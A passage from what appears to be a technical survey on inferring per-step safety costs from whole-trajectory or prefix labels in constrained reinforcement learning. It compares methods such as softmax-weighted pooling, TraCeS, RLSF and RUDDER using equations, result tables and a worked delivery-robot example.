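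Another of their experiments measured how well a model ranked the time steps that mattered in artificial records of web traffic, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.68 when the model judged each step separately. It fell to 0.52 when a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, fed into the step scores, but rose to 0.71 when the same information affected only the weights on those scores. For a robot, this favours using the history to decide how much each state counts in the segment, but computing a state's cost from that state alone, unless the cost really does depend on the history.

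### Finding the first faulty step from the final answer

The same task arises when language models solve mathematics problems step by step. Checking a final answer is easy, but finding the step that went wrong requires careful reading. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model to find that step using only whether the final answer was right. They assume that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is correct, which is the any-unsafe-state rule with "wrong" in place of "unsafe".

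The model scores prefixes rather than single steps because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on an earlier mistake. As with Low and colleagues' prefix labels, the labels along a chain change at most once. If the first error is at step 4 of 10, the labels are three 0s followed by seven 1s. But here, training uses only the last label. The first prefix with a high score marks the faulty step.

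When Jia and colleagues tried maximum pooling, accuracy at first improved and then collapsed. Maximum pooling seems the natural choice because the label of the chain is the maximum of its prefix labels. But on 1,024 wrong solutions, the trained model scored all the early prefixes near zero and only the last one high. The last prefix is the whole solution, so it contains everything needed to predict the label. Once it has the highest score, maximum pooling sends no gradient to any other prefix.

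Softmax-weighted pooling gives every prefix some weight. The table shows the loss for three possible sets of scores on a wrong ten-step solution whose first error is at step 4.

| Prefixes that the model calls wrong | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last | 0.0004 | 0.059 | 1.46 |
| Step 4 onwards (correct) | 0.00002 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| All ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |

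Maximum pooling gives all three a loss of zero. At a temperature of 1, the softmax rule strongly penalises the collapsed solution, but blaming the three correct prefixes also lowers the loss. Only solutions that begin similarly and reach right answers can counteract this. At 0.1, blaming the correct prefixes lowers the loss very little, but the rule also barely penalises collapse.

Jia and colleagues treat the weights as constants when they calculate the gradient. Otherwise, an unsafe label gives an extra increase to prefix scores that are already high, and an early wrong guess can reinforce itself. This change raised their average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3 in a controlled comparison.

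### The consistency theorem and its temperature

Jia and colleagues prove that, under one condition on the data, a low enough temperature makes the true labels the only scores that minimise the expected loss. (Items that almost never occur are an exception.) The condition is that there is some number $M$ such that, for every set $S$ of innocent items,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the bag is positive and contains an item from } S)}{\Pr(\text{the bag is negative and contains an item from } S)} \le M.$$

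This means innocent items must appear often enough in negative bags. For a single item, this is the same as Doran and Ray's requirement, with $\gamma = 1/(1+M)$. In the robot's 100 runs, Ramp appears in 45 unsafe runs and 20 safe ones, so $M$ is 2.25. Without those 20 safe runs, no finite $M$ would exist, so the theorem would not apply.

The robot example also shows why the temperature matters. At a temperature of 0.2, correctly blaming only the wet floor gives an average loss of 0.009 per run, while blaming the ramp as well gives 0.79. At a temperature of 1, blaming only the wet floor gives 0.33 and blaming both gives 0.27, so the softmax rule would wrongly penalise the ramp, as RLSF's surrogate does.

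The proof's conditions hold for these runs at any temperature below about 0.29. They always require a temperature below 0.5, and the limit falls as bags get longer or $M$ gets larger. The paper's main experiments use a temperature of 1, so the theorem does not cover them. The theorem also describes only the best possible scores, not whether training will find them.

### Results on ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains about 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, in which people marked the first error, if any. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of how often the model finds the exact first error in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a solution without errors. Jia and colleagues trained on 445,000 solutions with final-answer labels, using language models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table compares their method with the next best on each model. The four problem sets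 are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, softmax-weighted pooling | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| 7B, PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| 3B, softmax-weighted pooling | 48.4 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 37.6 |
| 3B, ImplicitPRM | 54.8 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 12.4 | 30.9 |

PQM needs estimates of where the first error is, which come from sampling many continuations of each solution. ImplicitPRM uses only final answers, but it adds up the step scores, so every step gets equal credit. Softmax-weighted pooling needs no sampling and had the best average on both models. On the 7B model, its lead came entirely from the two easier sets.

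The models make different kinds of error, which the averages don't show. On Omni-MATH, the 7B model accepted 85% of the error-free solutions but found the exact first error in only 11% of the faulty ones. The 3B model found the first error in 21% of the faulty solutions but rejected about half of the error-free ones. The theorem's condition is also least likely to hold on hard problems, because a correct opening to a hard problem rarely leads to a right answer and so appears mostly in wrong solutions.

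Raising the temperature lowered scores on GSM8K but raised them on the two hardest sets. Jia and colleagues explain that a higher temperature helps the model find more of the wrong prefixes in a solution with many errors, but risks blaming correct ones. The best temperature was 1 in the main experiments, 0.2 on a smaller set of human-checked solutions, and 0.03 on questions from 14 subjects including law and physics. They chose the value of 1 using the human-marked errors in the MATH set. So the method needs no step labels for training, but choosing the temperature well may require a few.

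Two versions of a 4B model were trained on 30,000 human-checked solutions to measure what is lost without step labels. One was trained only on whether each solution contained an error, and the other on the label of every step. Without step labels, softmax-weighted pooling with a temperature of 0.2 reached an average F1 of 64.3, close to the version with step labels and better than mean, attention and conjunctive pooling. On the questions from 14 subjects, it scored 46.0, against 49.5 with step labels. Both versions rejected about two thirds of the error-free solutions to these questions, so coarse labels were not the main cause of the false blame.

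People who had checked the reasoning assigned these labels. If the labels were based on final answers instead, a faulty solution that reached the right answer by luck would be mislabeled "safe", which is the more damaging kind of labeling error. To test the effect of such errors, Jia and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct solutions with faulty ones and kept the label "correct". The average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

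### From reasoning steps to robot states

The collapse onto the last prefix will probably also happen in control. Any model that scores a state using the whole history up to that point could predict the label from the final step alone. A model that scores each state on its own could do the same if the last state reveals the outcome, for example, because the simulator stops the run after a collision. Plotting the average score against position in unsafe runs, as Jia and colleagues did, would reveal the problem.

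Prefix scores would also need converting before they could serve as costs, because using them directly would penalise the robot for everything it did after its first violation. The rise in the score from one step to the next is a better measure of blame, but it identifies only the first violation.

Length is a bigger obstacle. The reasoning chains mostly had fewer than a few dozen steps, and Jia and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their rule works on bags of hundreds or thousands. If one state in a 1,000-step run is unsafe and the model scores every state correctly, the pooled score is 0.003 at a temperature of 1 and 0.96 at 0.1. At the higher temperature, the model could fit the unsafe label only by scoring most of the run as unsafe. With $M = 2.25$, the proof would require a temperature below about 0.05, where the rule is so close to taking the maximum that only the highest-scoring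 state gets much gradient.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses maximum pooling to train a failure detector for robots that follow language instructions using camera images. The detector learns from success and failure labels on whole runs. Training pushes the highest step score in a failed run above the highest step score in a successful one. *FailureSpot* (2026) adds a label for every time step, which lets researchers check directly whether a detector finds the right moment. But it counts a step as a failure when the robot stops making meaningful progress on its task, so its labels can miss dangerous steps where the robot is still making progress.

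Both are detectors, and Jia and colleagues tested their scores only for finding errors and choosing between finished answers. They leave reinforcement learning to future work and warn that a policy may learn to exploit the scores. Training a policy on pooled costs would also change which states appear together in later segments, so a temperature that works for the first batch of runs may not work for the next.

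## Letting the blame depend on what happened earlier

A kitchen robot that washes its gripper and then picks up a salad is safe, while one that picks up the salad and then washes is not. Both runs contain the same two states, so any sum, product or maximum of fixed state costs is the same for both. No cost that depends only on the current state can fit both labels.

*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) includes a test with such a rule. An agent crossing a square from the bottom-left corner to the top-right may head for the goal only after visiting the top-left corner. Two of the methods compared learn from a reward at each step and cannot express this rule. For them, the experimenters subtracted a penalty from the reward at every step of a run that broke the rule, much as RLSF copies an unsafe label to every state.

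Cumulative limits cause a milder problem. Fixed costs can fit the labels if the model adds them up and compares the total with the right limit, but a product of fixed safety probabilities cannot. With a limit of 25, the prediction should change from safe to unsafe between the 25th and 26th costly steps. If every costly state has $p = 0.973$, the product falls below one half at that point, but it gives a run with 10 costly steps only a 76% chance of being safe and a run with 50 still a 25% chance.

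Other rules depend on a recent stretch of behaviour. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) forbid a simulated car from spending more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safety zone. The car may spend three of those steps outside, but a fourth is a violation.

The dependence on earlier events can also come from the labeller. People rating a past experience give extra weight to its most intense moment and its end, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) lists such biases, along with changes of mood, among the reasons to model history. It leaves open whether an agent should act on the bias or correct for it. With safety labels, a model that reproduced the peak-end rule could train a policy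 to treat an earlier near miss as acceptable if the trajectory ends smoothly.

In all these cases, blame can depend on the current state alone if the state includes the missing information, such as a flag for whether the gripper is clean or a count of the costly steps so far. A researcher who knows the rule can add this information by hand. If only the labels are available, the model has to learn which past information to keep.

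### Learning a memory from numeric scores

Early and colleagues treated this as a multiple-instance problem, with trajectories as bags and steps as instances. Their labels were numbers, not binary verdicts. Each trajectory had a total score, or return, which they assumed to be a sum of rewards that depend on a hidden state $h$:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t).$$

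The hidden state summarises the run so far, and the function $\delta$ updates it at every step. The model learns both $R$ and $\delta$ by making its predicted totals match the labels.

A script computed the labels for five tasks. In four of them, an agent moves around a square towards a treasure zone, and the visible state contains only the agent's position.

- **Timer:** the treasure takes away a point per step for the first 50 steps and pays a point per step after that.
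- **Moving:** the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- **Key:** the treasure pays only if the agent has already visited another zone to collect a key.
- **Charger:** the treasure pays more if the agent has spent longer in a charging zone.
- **Lunar Lander:** a spacecraft has to stay on its landing pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

Early and colleagues compared four network designs. Three use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries information from step to step. The table gives each design's mean squared error on the Key task.

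| Design | How it produces a reward for each step | Error in returns | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance Space NN | Scores each step without memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Embedding Space LSTM | Predicts only the total, then takes the change in its prediction at each step | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Instance Space LSTM | Scores each step from the memory | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| CSC Instance Space LSTM | Scores each step from the memory and the current input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

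The Embedding Space LSTM predicted returns best, but its step rewards were hardly better than those of the network without memory. Its training loss used only the prediction after the last step. Such a network could fit every label by predicting zero until the last step and then predicting the correct total, which would assign all the reward to the last step. The other three designs compute step rewards during training and add them up, so each step reward affects the loss directly.

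An agent trained on a history-dependent reward needs the memory too. Early and colleagues gave their agents the learned hidden state as an extra input. Agents with the true reward but no hidden state performed poorly. Agents trained with the CSC design came closest to the performance of agents given both the true reward and the true hidden state, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point theoretically. When feedback depends on the whole trajectory, the best policy may also have to depend on the past.

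Numeric returns are much more informative than safety labels, and none of them came from people. Low and Kumar instead used binary labels, with a recurrent network that gives each step a log-probability of being safe, given the steps before it. They labeled about 400,000 runs per task with a script, far more than people could label. A policy that could not see the network's memory did worse on three of their tasks but still did reasonably well on most, perhaps because the current state often gives some information about earlier steps.

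### How TraCeS divides the blame

Low and colleagues presented TraCeS at ICML in 2026. It learns from prefix labels, without access to the true costs or the limit, and needs thousands of labelled runs instead of hundreds of thousands.

Its assumption that violations are irreversible holds for a crash, entry into a forbidden area or an overspent budget, but not for some other plausible rules. For example, a robot that has to keep its average speed over the whole run below some value can start too fast and recover by slowing down.

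Let $P_t$ be the estimated probability that a run has not yet violated the constraint by step $t$, with $P_0 = 1$. If a violation can't be undone, this probability can never rise. TraCeS writes it as a product of per-step factors:

$$P_t = f_1 f_2 \cdots f_t, \qquad f_t = \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}.$$

Each factor is the estimated chance of getting through one more step without a violation, given that none has happened so far. The cost of a step is $-\log f_t$, so a factor of 1 means no blame, and a factor near 0 means a lot. For example:

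| Step | $P_t$ | Factor $f_t$ | Cost $-\log f_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Although the run has almost certainly failed by step 4, that step gets little blame because it adds little to the evidence of a violation.

Each factor in TraCeS can depend on everything before it, unlike the factors in the exact likelihood for the any-unsafe-state rule, so the product doesn't have to assume independence. For the robot that stands for ten steps on one patch of floor with $p = 0.9$, the first factor can be 0.9 and the other nine 1, which gives the correct 0.9 instead of 0.35. If the limit is 25 costly steps, the factors can stay near 1 for the first 25 and drop at the 26th.

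TraCeS estimates the factors with a small recurrent network that updates its memory at each step using the current state. A second network compares the memory before and after the update and outputs a log-normal distribution. TraCeS draws a number $U$ from this distribution and sets $\log f_t = -U$. Because $U$ is always positive, every factor $f_t$ is between 0 and 1.

Training fits the resulting probabilities to the prefix labels using the exact likelihood, computed in log space. Low and colleagues keep each $\log f_t$ at −7 or above, so no single step can cut the probability to less than about 0.0009 of its previous value. Lowering this floor to −10 made no consistent difference on four tasks.

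The spread of the log-normal distribution measures the network's uncertainty, and TraCeS requests labels for the runs whose total cost is most uncertain relative to its size. With 1,000 labelled runs per task, this kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks. The average exceeded the limit on Hopper and BallRun when runs were chosen at random.

### From an acceptance rate to a cost limit

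The user of TraCeS chooses an acceptance rate $d$, the share of runs that should get a safe label. Low and colleagues use 0.9. The average of $P_T$, the probability that a whole run has no violation, must be at least $d$. But $P_T$ is a product of factors, and constrained reinforcement learning needs a limit on a sum of costs.

Jensen's inequality provides the link. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

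$$\log \mathbb{E}[P_T] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\log P_T] \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\log f_t\Big].$$

If the average total cost is at most $-\log d$, then the average of $P_T$ is at least $d$. For $d = 0.9$, the cost limit is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$. Any standard algorithm can use the costs and this limit. Low and colleagues use PPO-Lagrangian and also give the network's memory to the policy and the cost critic.

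The converted limit is stricter than a 90% acceptance rate, and the constraint becomes tighter as the network becomes more confident. If safe runs have a total cost of zero and each unsafe run has one step at the maximum cost of 7, the average stays below 0.105 only if at most 1.5% of runs are unsafe. If the network instead gives each unsafe run a 10% chance of being safe, the cost of such a run is 2.3, and up to 4.6% of runs can be unsafe.

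This fits the results of changing $d$. In tests on four tasks, lowering $d$ from 0.99 to 0.8 made little difference, except that the average cost on Hopper rose slightly above the limit. At 0.5, the average cost exceeded the limit on all four tasks.

The guarantee from Jensen's inequality applies only to the acceptance rate that the network predicts. The true rate may be lower if the network's predictions are wrong for the runs that the current policy produces, so TraCeS retrains the network on newly labelled runs as the policy changes.

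### Why a learned cost and limit are ambiguous

A simpler approach is to learn a fixed cost for each state and a limit at the same time. Low and colleagues built this cost-and-threshold baseline for comparison. It predicts the probability that a run is safe as

$$P = \sigma\Big(\hat b - \sum_t \hat c(s_t)\Big),$$

where $\hat c$ is the learned cost, $\hat b$ is the learned limit, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

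Adding the same constant to the limit and to every run's total cost leaves all the predictions unchanged. The delivery robot's routes all begin at Dock, so the model could add 5 to both the cost of Dock and the limit and still fit every label equally well. The cost it assigns to Dock is therefore arbitrary, even with prefix labels, because every prefix also contains Dock.

If all labelled runs have the same length, the model can also spread the constant evenly over the steps. The predictions for those runs stay the same, but a run that ends early would look safer than it is. Low and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity may have contributed to the baseline's erratic results. TraCeS has no adjustable limit that could offset a constant, and a run's label directly constrains its total cost.

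### Results on twelve tasks

The tests covered four running robots, four circling tasks and four tasks in which a robot runs along an avenue. The true limit was always 25 costly steps. Each result is an average over eight random seeds, with 100 test runs per trained policy. A script labelled prefixes every 20 steps in the first two groups and every 5 steps in the avenue tasks.

The table shows average reward and cost for the remaining eight tasks. The last column gives the number of labelled runs multiplied by the number of checkpoints in a full-length run.

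| Task | True costs (PPO-Lagrangian) | Cost-and-threshold baseline | TraCeS | Runs labelled for TraCeS | Prefix labels, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 40.2 / 22.7 | 41.1 / 19.8 | 5,465 | 137,000 |
| Car Circle 2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 15.3 / 44.0 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 4,341 | 109,000 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 3,097 / 20.3 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 4,657 | 233,000 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,620 / 284.2 | 1,611 / 17.1 | 2,993 | 150,000 |
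| AntRun | 684 / 25.4 | 655 / 33.3 | 591 / 21.4 | 6,521 | 261,000 |
| BallRun | 580 / 17.8 | 486 / 35.3 | 457 / 24.7 | 2,627 | 53,000 |
| CarRun | 578 / 22.0 | 569 / 13.3 | 568 / 23.3 | 8,832 | 353,000 |
| DroneRun | 459 / 33.2 | 446 / 18.1 | 440 / 13.6 | 3,494 | 140,000 |

TraCeS kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which used the true costs, did so on seven, and the baseline did so on five. TraCeS's reward was 79% to 99% of PPO-Lagrangian's on every task except Hopper, where PPO-Lagrangian did badly. The baseline used 12,000 labelled runs on the circling tasks and 6,000 on the others, which was more than TraCeS used, except on AntRun and CarRun.

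Because violations are irreversible, a person could supply all the prefix labels for a run by marking its first unsafe checkpoint. This makes the large number of labels more manageable, but a few thousand runs per task is still a lot of video to watch. With only 1,000 labelled runs per task, the average cost stayed within the limit on every task, though the reward on Walker2d fell by a quarter.

These counts exclude the labelled runs from an existing dataset that Low and colleagues used to pretrain the network before policy training began. When they repeated four tasks without this pretraining, average costs stayed within the limit, but rewards were 2% to 18% lower.

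An average cost below 25 does not mean that most runs were acceptable. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee that each run stays within it. BallRun's average of 24.7 could come from runs that all cost about that much, or from equal numbers of runs that cost 19.4 and 30, in which case half would be unsafe. TraCeS is designed to control the share of acceptable runs, but the main results do not include it.

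In another test, Low and colleagues raised the true limit to 50 without giving the algorithm the new value. The average costs on four tasks rose to between 39 and 50, so TraCeS had learned the looser limit from the labels alone.

Another TraCeS experiment used 1,000 labelled runs and flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at random. The paper concludes that TraCeS tolerates moderate noise, but on Hopper the average cost exceeded the limit at all three noise levels, at 34, 27 and 49 respectively. On AntRun, 20% noise cut the reward by more than a third. Random flips can also put a safe label after an unsafe one in the same run, which would not happen if a person marked only the first violation.

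### Blaming the step that crosses the limit

Suppose a run has 40 costly steps and the limit is 25. The labels change at the 26th costly step, so a network that fits them well gives that step nearly all the blame. In the examples that Low and colleagues plot, the learned cost tends to peak near the step where the total crosses the limit. But each of the first 25 costly steps added as much to the total as the 26th, and removing any one of them would have kept the total within the limit at that step.

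The same thing happens with the delivery robot if Ramp and Wet floor each cost 1 and the limit is 1. The robot reaches the wet floor second, so TraCeS would blame the wet floor and not the ramp. It would do the same if the wet floor were the only unsafe state, so we can't tell from the learned costs which rule the labeller used.

This does little harm to policy training, because the cost critic takes the network's memory as input and can learn that another costly step is more dangerous when the allowance is nearly used up. Without the memory, the critic would have to give a state the same average value whether it came early or late in the run. The peak is more misleading for a person trying to find out what went wrong, because the behaviour to correct may lie in the 25 steps before it. Low and colleagues describe the learned costs as signals for control, not as a recovery of the true costs.

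Labels at checkpoints every 20 steps determine only the product of the factors between checkpoints, so within one run, any division of blame over those 20 steps fits equally well. The network can narrow down the division only by comparing runs in which the crossing falls at different points between checkpoints. With a single label at the end, the same ambiguity covers the whole run.

The labels also stop being informative after the first violation. Once $P_t$ is close to zero, the costs of later steps barely affect the loss. A policy that has already exceeded its cost budget may therefore have little incentive to avoid further costly steps. This matters if each of those steps causes more harm, but not if the violation is a crash that ends the run.

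### Return decomposition

Work on delayed rewards offers another way to divide a result among steps. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains an LSTM to predict the final return at every step of a run, then sets each step's reward to the change in this prediction. Early and colleagues' Embedding Space LSTM also used differences between predictions, but it was not trained to make the earlier predictions correct.

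When the outcome is binary, the credit or blame for a step is the change in the probability of success. For the delivery robot, 45% of all runs end with an unsafe label, compared with 69% of runs that cross the ramp (45 of 65). The table compares the two ways of dividing the blame for a run that crosses the wet floor. It assumes perfect predictions and, for TraCeS, a prefix label after every step.

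| State | Chance that the run ends up unsafe | RUDDER's blame | TraCeS's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 45% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Ramp | 69% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Wet floor | 100% | 0.31 | 7 |
| Goal | 100% | 0 | 0 |

RUDDER assigns blame to the ramp because this robot often turns towards the wet floor afterwards. If the robot goes into the hall instead, the chance of an unsafe label drops to zero, and the hall gets a credit of 0.69 that cancels the earlier blame. The total is right for both routes, so the ramp's blame does not distort the choice between them. RUDDER builds this prediction into the rewards, while TraCeS leaves it to the cost critic. RUDDER's approach speeds up learning when rewards are long delayed, but its blame changes whenever the policy does.

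RUDDER can also miss the true cause. If a late state reveals the outcome, the network can rely on that state and ignore the action that led to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away" and address it by using the differences between consecutive states as inputs, so that late inputs contain less information about earlier events.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, use no memory. They assume that the return is a sum of rewards for single states and fit those rewards by least squares. To save computation on long runs, each update uses a random set $I$ of $K$ steps out of $T$ and scales up their sum:

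$$\Big(R(\tau) - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I}\hat r(s_t)\Big)^2.$$

On average, this loss equals the loss for the full sum plus a penalty on differences between the rewards within a run. The penalty favours smooth rewards, whereas TraCeS tends to produce a single peak. There are far fewer returns than steps, so many solutions fit the returns, and the penalty helps to choose among them. When $K = 1$ and all runs have the same length, the best reward for a state is the average return of the runs that contain it, divided by $T$. RLSF's surrogate averages labels in the same way, which made the ramp look unsafe.

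Binary labels under a cumulative limit do not fit the assumption that a run's label is the sum of its step costs. Runs with 0 and 20 costly steps are both labeled 0, and runs with 26 and 500 are both labeled 1. The assumption better fits the stop labels of Gelo and colleagues, who also use return decomposition. Their monitor ends each run at its first unsafe step, so the total cost of a run is 0 or 1.

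## Measuring and correcting the penalty on innocent states

A wrong penalty on the ramp does no harm to a robot that never uses the ramp. The damage depends on the policy as well as on the labels, and Chirra and colleagues prove a formula for RLSF that separates the two. Let $g(s)$ and $b(s)$ be the numbers of times that state $s$ appears in safe and unsafe segments of the labelled data. For any fixed policy $\pi$,

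$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat C] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{number of visits to safe states with } b(s) > g(s)\big],$$

where $\hat C$ is the learned total cost of a run and $C$ is the true one.

The proof compares the learned and true cost functions state by state. An unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so it has cost 1 under both. A safe state that appears at least as often in safe segments as in unsafe ones has cost 0 under both. A safe state that appears more often in unsafe segments has a learned cost of 1 but a true cost of 0, so each visit to it adds 1 to the gap between the two totals. If the algorithm discounts future costs, later visits add less.

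In the robot's 100 runs, Ramp is the only safe state of this kind, with 20 safe appearances and 45 unsafe ones. A policy's excess cost is therefore the number of times it crosses the ramp per run.

| Policy | True cost per run | Learned cost per run | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Corridor, then Hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Ramp, then Hall | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Ramp, then Wet floor | 1 | 2 | 1 |
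| The mix of routes in the 100 runs | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.65 |

A robot that always takes the ramp and then the hall is safe, but its learned cost is as high as the true cost of crossing the wet floor on every run. With a cost limit of zero, RLSF would allow only the corridor. If the corridor is a long detour, this mistake delays the robot unnecessarily.

### When most labels are unsafe

Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 runs cross the wet floor, 15 take the ramp and the hall, and 25 take the corridor.

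| State | Safe / all appearances | $p$ | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 40 / 100 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Ramp | 15 / 75 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor | 25 / 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor | 0 / 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hall | 40 / 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal | 40 / 100 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

RLSF now blames Dock and Goal too. Every run visits each of them once, so their $p$ is the share of runs with a safe label. When more than half of the labels are unsafe, RLSF blames every state that all runs visit, even if it is harmless.

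The three routes now have learned costs of 4, 3 and 2, while their true costs are 1, 0 and 0. No policy that reaches the goal can keep its learned cost below 2. With a cost limit of zero, the weight $\lambda$ on cost rises after every batch until reward hardly matters. The behaviour with the lowest learned cost is then to drive through the corridor, park in the hall and stay there, because this avoids the cost of Goal.

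An early policy can cause this imbalance, which remains in the data after the policy improves. If 80 of the first 100 labelled runs are unsafe and only 10% of later ones are, RLSF needs 75 more labelled runs before it classifies Dock as safe. It may not get them, because it requests labels only for runs with enough unfamiliar states, and later safe runs may visit only familiar ones. This rule saves labelling effort, but it favours early runs over the later ones that would correct the count.

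With a fixed dataset, later runs can't restore the balance. Gelo and colleagues warn that their method, which spreads the cost of a stop signal over earlier steps, may also produce over-cautious policies if most of the data are unsafe. They add that it finds statistical associations, so it identifies risky situations and not necessarily the actions that cause the harm. This is the same problem as with the ramp, even though their method does not copy labels.

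### The safety guarantee and its premises

The excess in the formula is never negative, which is the basis of Chirra and colleagues' guarantee that a policy within the limit under the learned costs is also within it under the true ones. Over-penalisation would then be the price of a guarantee, and for some applications a fair one. But the guarantee has four premises:

- The labeller follows the any-unsafe-state rule.
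- The labels contain no mistakes.
- Every unsafe state that the policy can reach appears in the labelled data.
- The classifier fits the data well enough to reach the surrogate's optimum.

The second premise is stricter than necessary. The proof uses $p = 0$ for every unsafe state, but RLSF's cut-off is one half, so an unsafe state keeps its cost of 1 as long as the labeller misses it in fewer than half of its segments. The other three premises have no such margin. For example, an unsafe state that never appears in the data gets whatever value the network extrapolates.

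The guarantee also covers only policies that stay within the limit under the learned costs, and training may not find such a policy.

In Point Circle, where the limit was zero, RLSF's policies broke the constraint on 1.9% of steps. The standard error over six seeds was 0.09 percentage points, so the violation rate was consistent across runs. A script applied the any-unsafe-state rule without mistakes, which leaves the data, the classifier and the policy training as possible causes. The robot earns its reward by circling in a space with a safety line on each side, and positions just inside and just outside a line give a network almost identical inputs. If the classifier learned a line slightly too far out, the policy would commit small violations steadily.

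Policy training probably contributed as well. Even with the true costs, PPO-Lagrangian had violations on 0.4% of steps in its best run. Chirra and colleagues' plot for Point Circle shows that the learned costs slightly overestimate the true costs. If that holds for the final policy, then the policy exceeded the limit even under its learned costs, so the guarantee would still be valid but would not have applied.

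### Evidence of excess caution

A low true cost does not prove that a method over-penalises, so comparing the method with a policy trained with the true costs is more informative. In the tests by Low and colleagues, that policy, PPO-Lagrangian, had a cost of only 2.1 against a limit of 25 on HalfCheetah, so RLSF's 0.5 there is little evidence of over-penalising. The gap was much larger on Point Circle 1, where RLSF's cost was 1.6 and the true-cost policy's was 21.5. On Ant, RLSF had a cost of 5.8 and earned a reward of 2,221, while TraCeS had a cost of 19.5 and earned 2,885 with about half as many labelled runs. The true-cost policy earned 3,313.

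When Low and colleagues doubled the cost limit to 50, RLSF's cost on Ant was 4.4, still below the old limit of 25. Its reward fell to 1,737, although it also had far fewer labelled runs (about 1,200 instead of 9,000). The true-cost policy's cost doubled to 28.5.

Leaving some of the allowance unused does not always reduce reward much. On Point Circle 1, TraCeS earned slightly more reward than RLSF, but with only 3,000 labelled runs, slightly fewer than RLSF's average, it earned 40.6 against RLSF's 41.9. RLSF's caution therefore did not measurably reduce its reward relative to TraCeS on this task.

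RLSF's average cost on Car Circle 1 was 33.8, which is over the limit. The guarantee does not cover this result, because the labels in these tests followed a cumulative limit of 25, which violates the first premise. Suppose a run contains $n$ costly steps, all in the same kind of state. About 25 of them come before the label changes, so they enter RLSF's data as safe, and the other $n - 25$ enter as unsafe. The steps labelled unsafe outnumber those labelled safe only if $n$ is above 50. Runs with fewer than 50 costly steps therefore push the classifier towards treating the costly state as safe.

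Harmless states after the change count as unsafe, so the same labels can make RLSF too cautious on one task and too lax on another. Li and colleagues' results may have this flaw too, because they generated their labels from the true cost and the limit. In their Push task, where a robot moves a box past obstacles, RLSF incurred a cost of 20 under a limit of 35 and earned a reward of 1.1, while the true-cost policy earned 4.8. The mismatch in labelling rules may account for part of this large loss.

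An experiment by Chirra and colleagues avoids the mismatch. They learned a cost function while training a simple robot called Point, then froze the function and used it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is harder to control. The function's inputs included only information about the task, such as the distance to the boundary, so it could work for both robots. The table gives averages over three seeds.

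| Task for Doggo | Labels behind the learned costs | Reward and violations, true costs | Reward and violations, transferred costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Whole episodes | 2.69, on 0.63% of steps | 2.00, on 0.18% of steps |
| Goal | Single steps | 1.45, total cost 40.9 | 1.20, total cost 37.3 |

With the transferred costs, Doggo earned 26% less reward on Circle and committed less than a third as many violations, as expected from over-penalisation. But it also earned 17% less on Goal, where every label covered a single step, so copying labels could not have caused false blame. Some of the loss on Circle may therefore come from the transfer itself, but three seeds are too few to tell how much.

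### How a wrong penalty protects itself from correction

A wrong penalty stays the same size in a fixed dataset, but during training it also changes which data are collected next. Suppose RLSF blames the ramp after the first 100 runs and the policy switches to the corridor. After 100 more runs, all safe, Dock's $p$ has risen from 0.55 to 0.78, but Ramp's is still 20/65, or 0.31, because no run has crossed the ramp since the switch.

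Another 25 safe crossings would bring the count to 45 safe and 45 unsafe, which is enough to clear the ramp of blame. A policy that still tried the ramp in 5% of runs, and always continued into the hall, would need 500 runs to produce those crossings. Even then, RLSF might not select them for labeling, since the ramp and the hall are familiar states.

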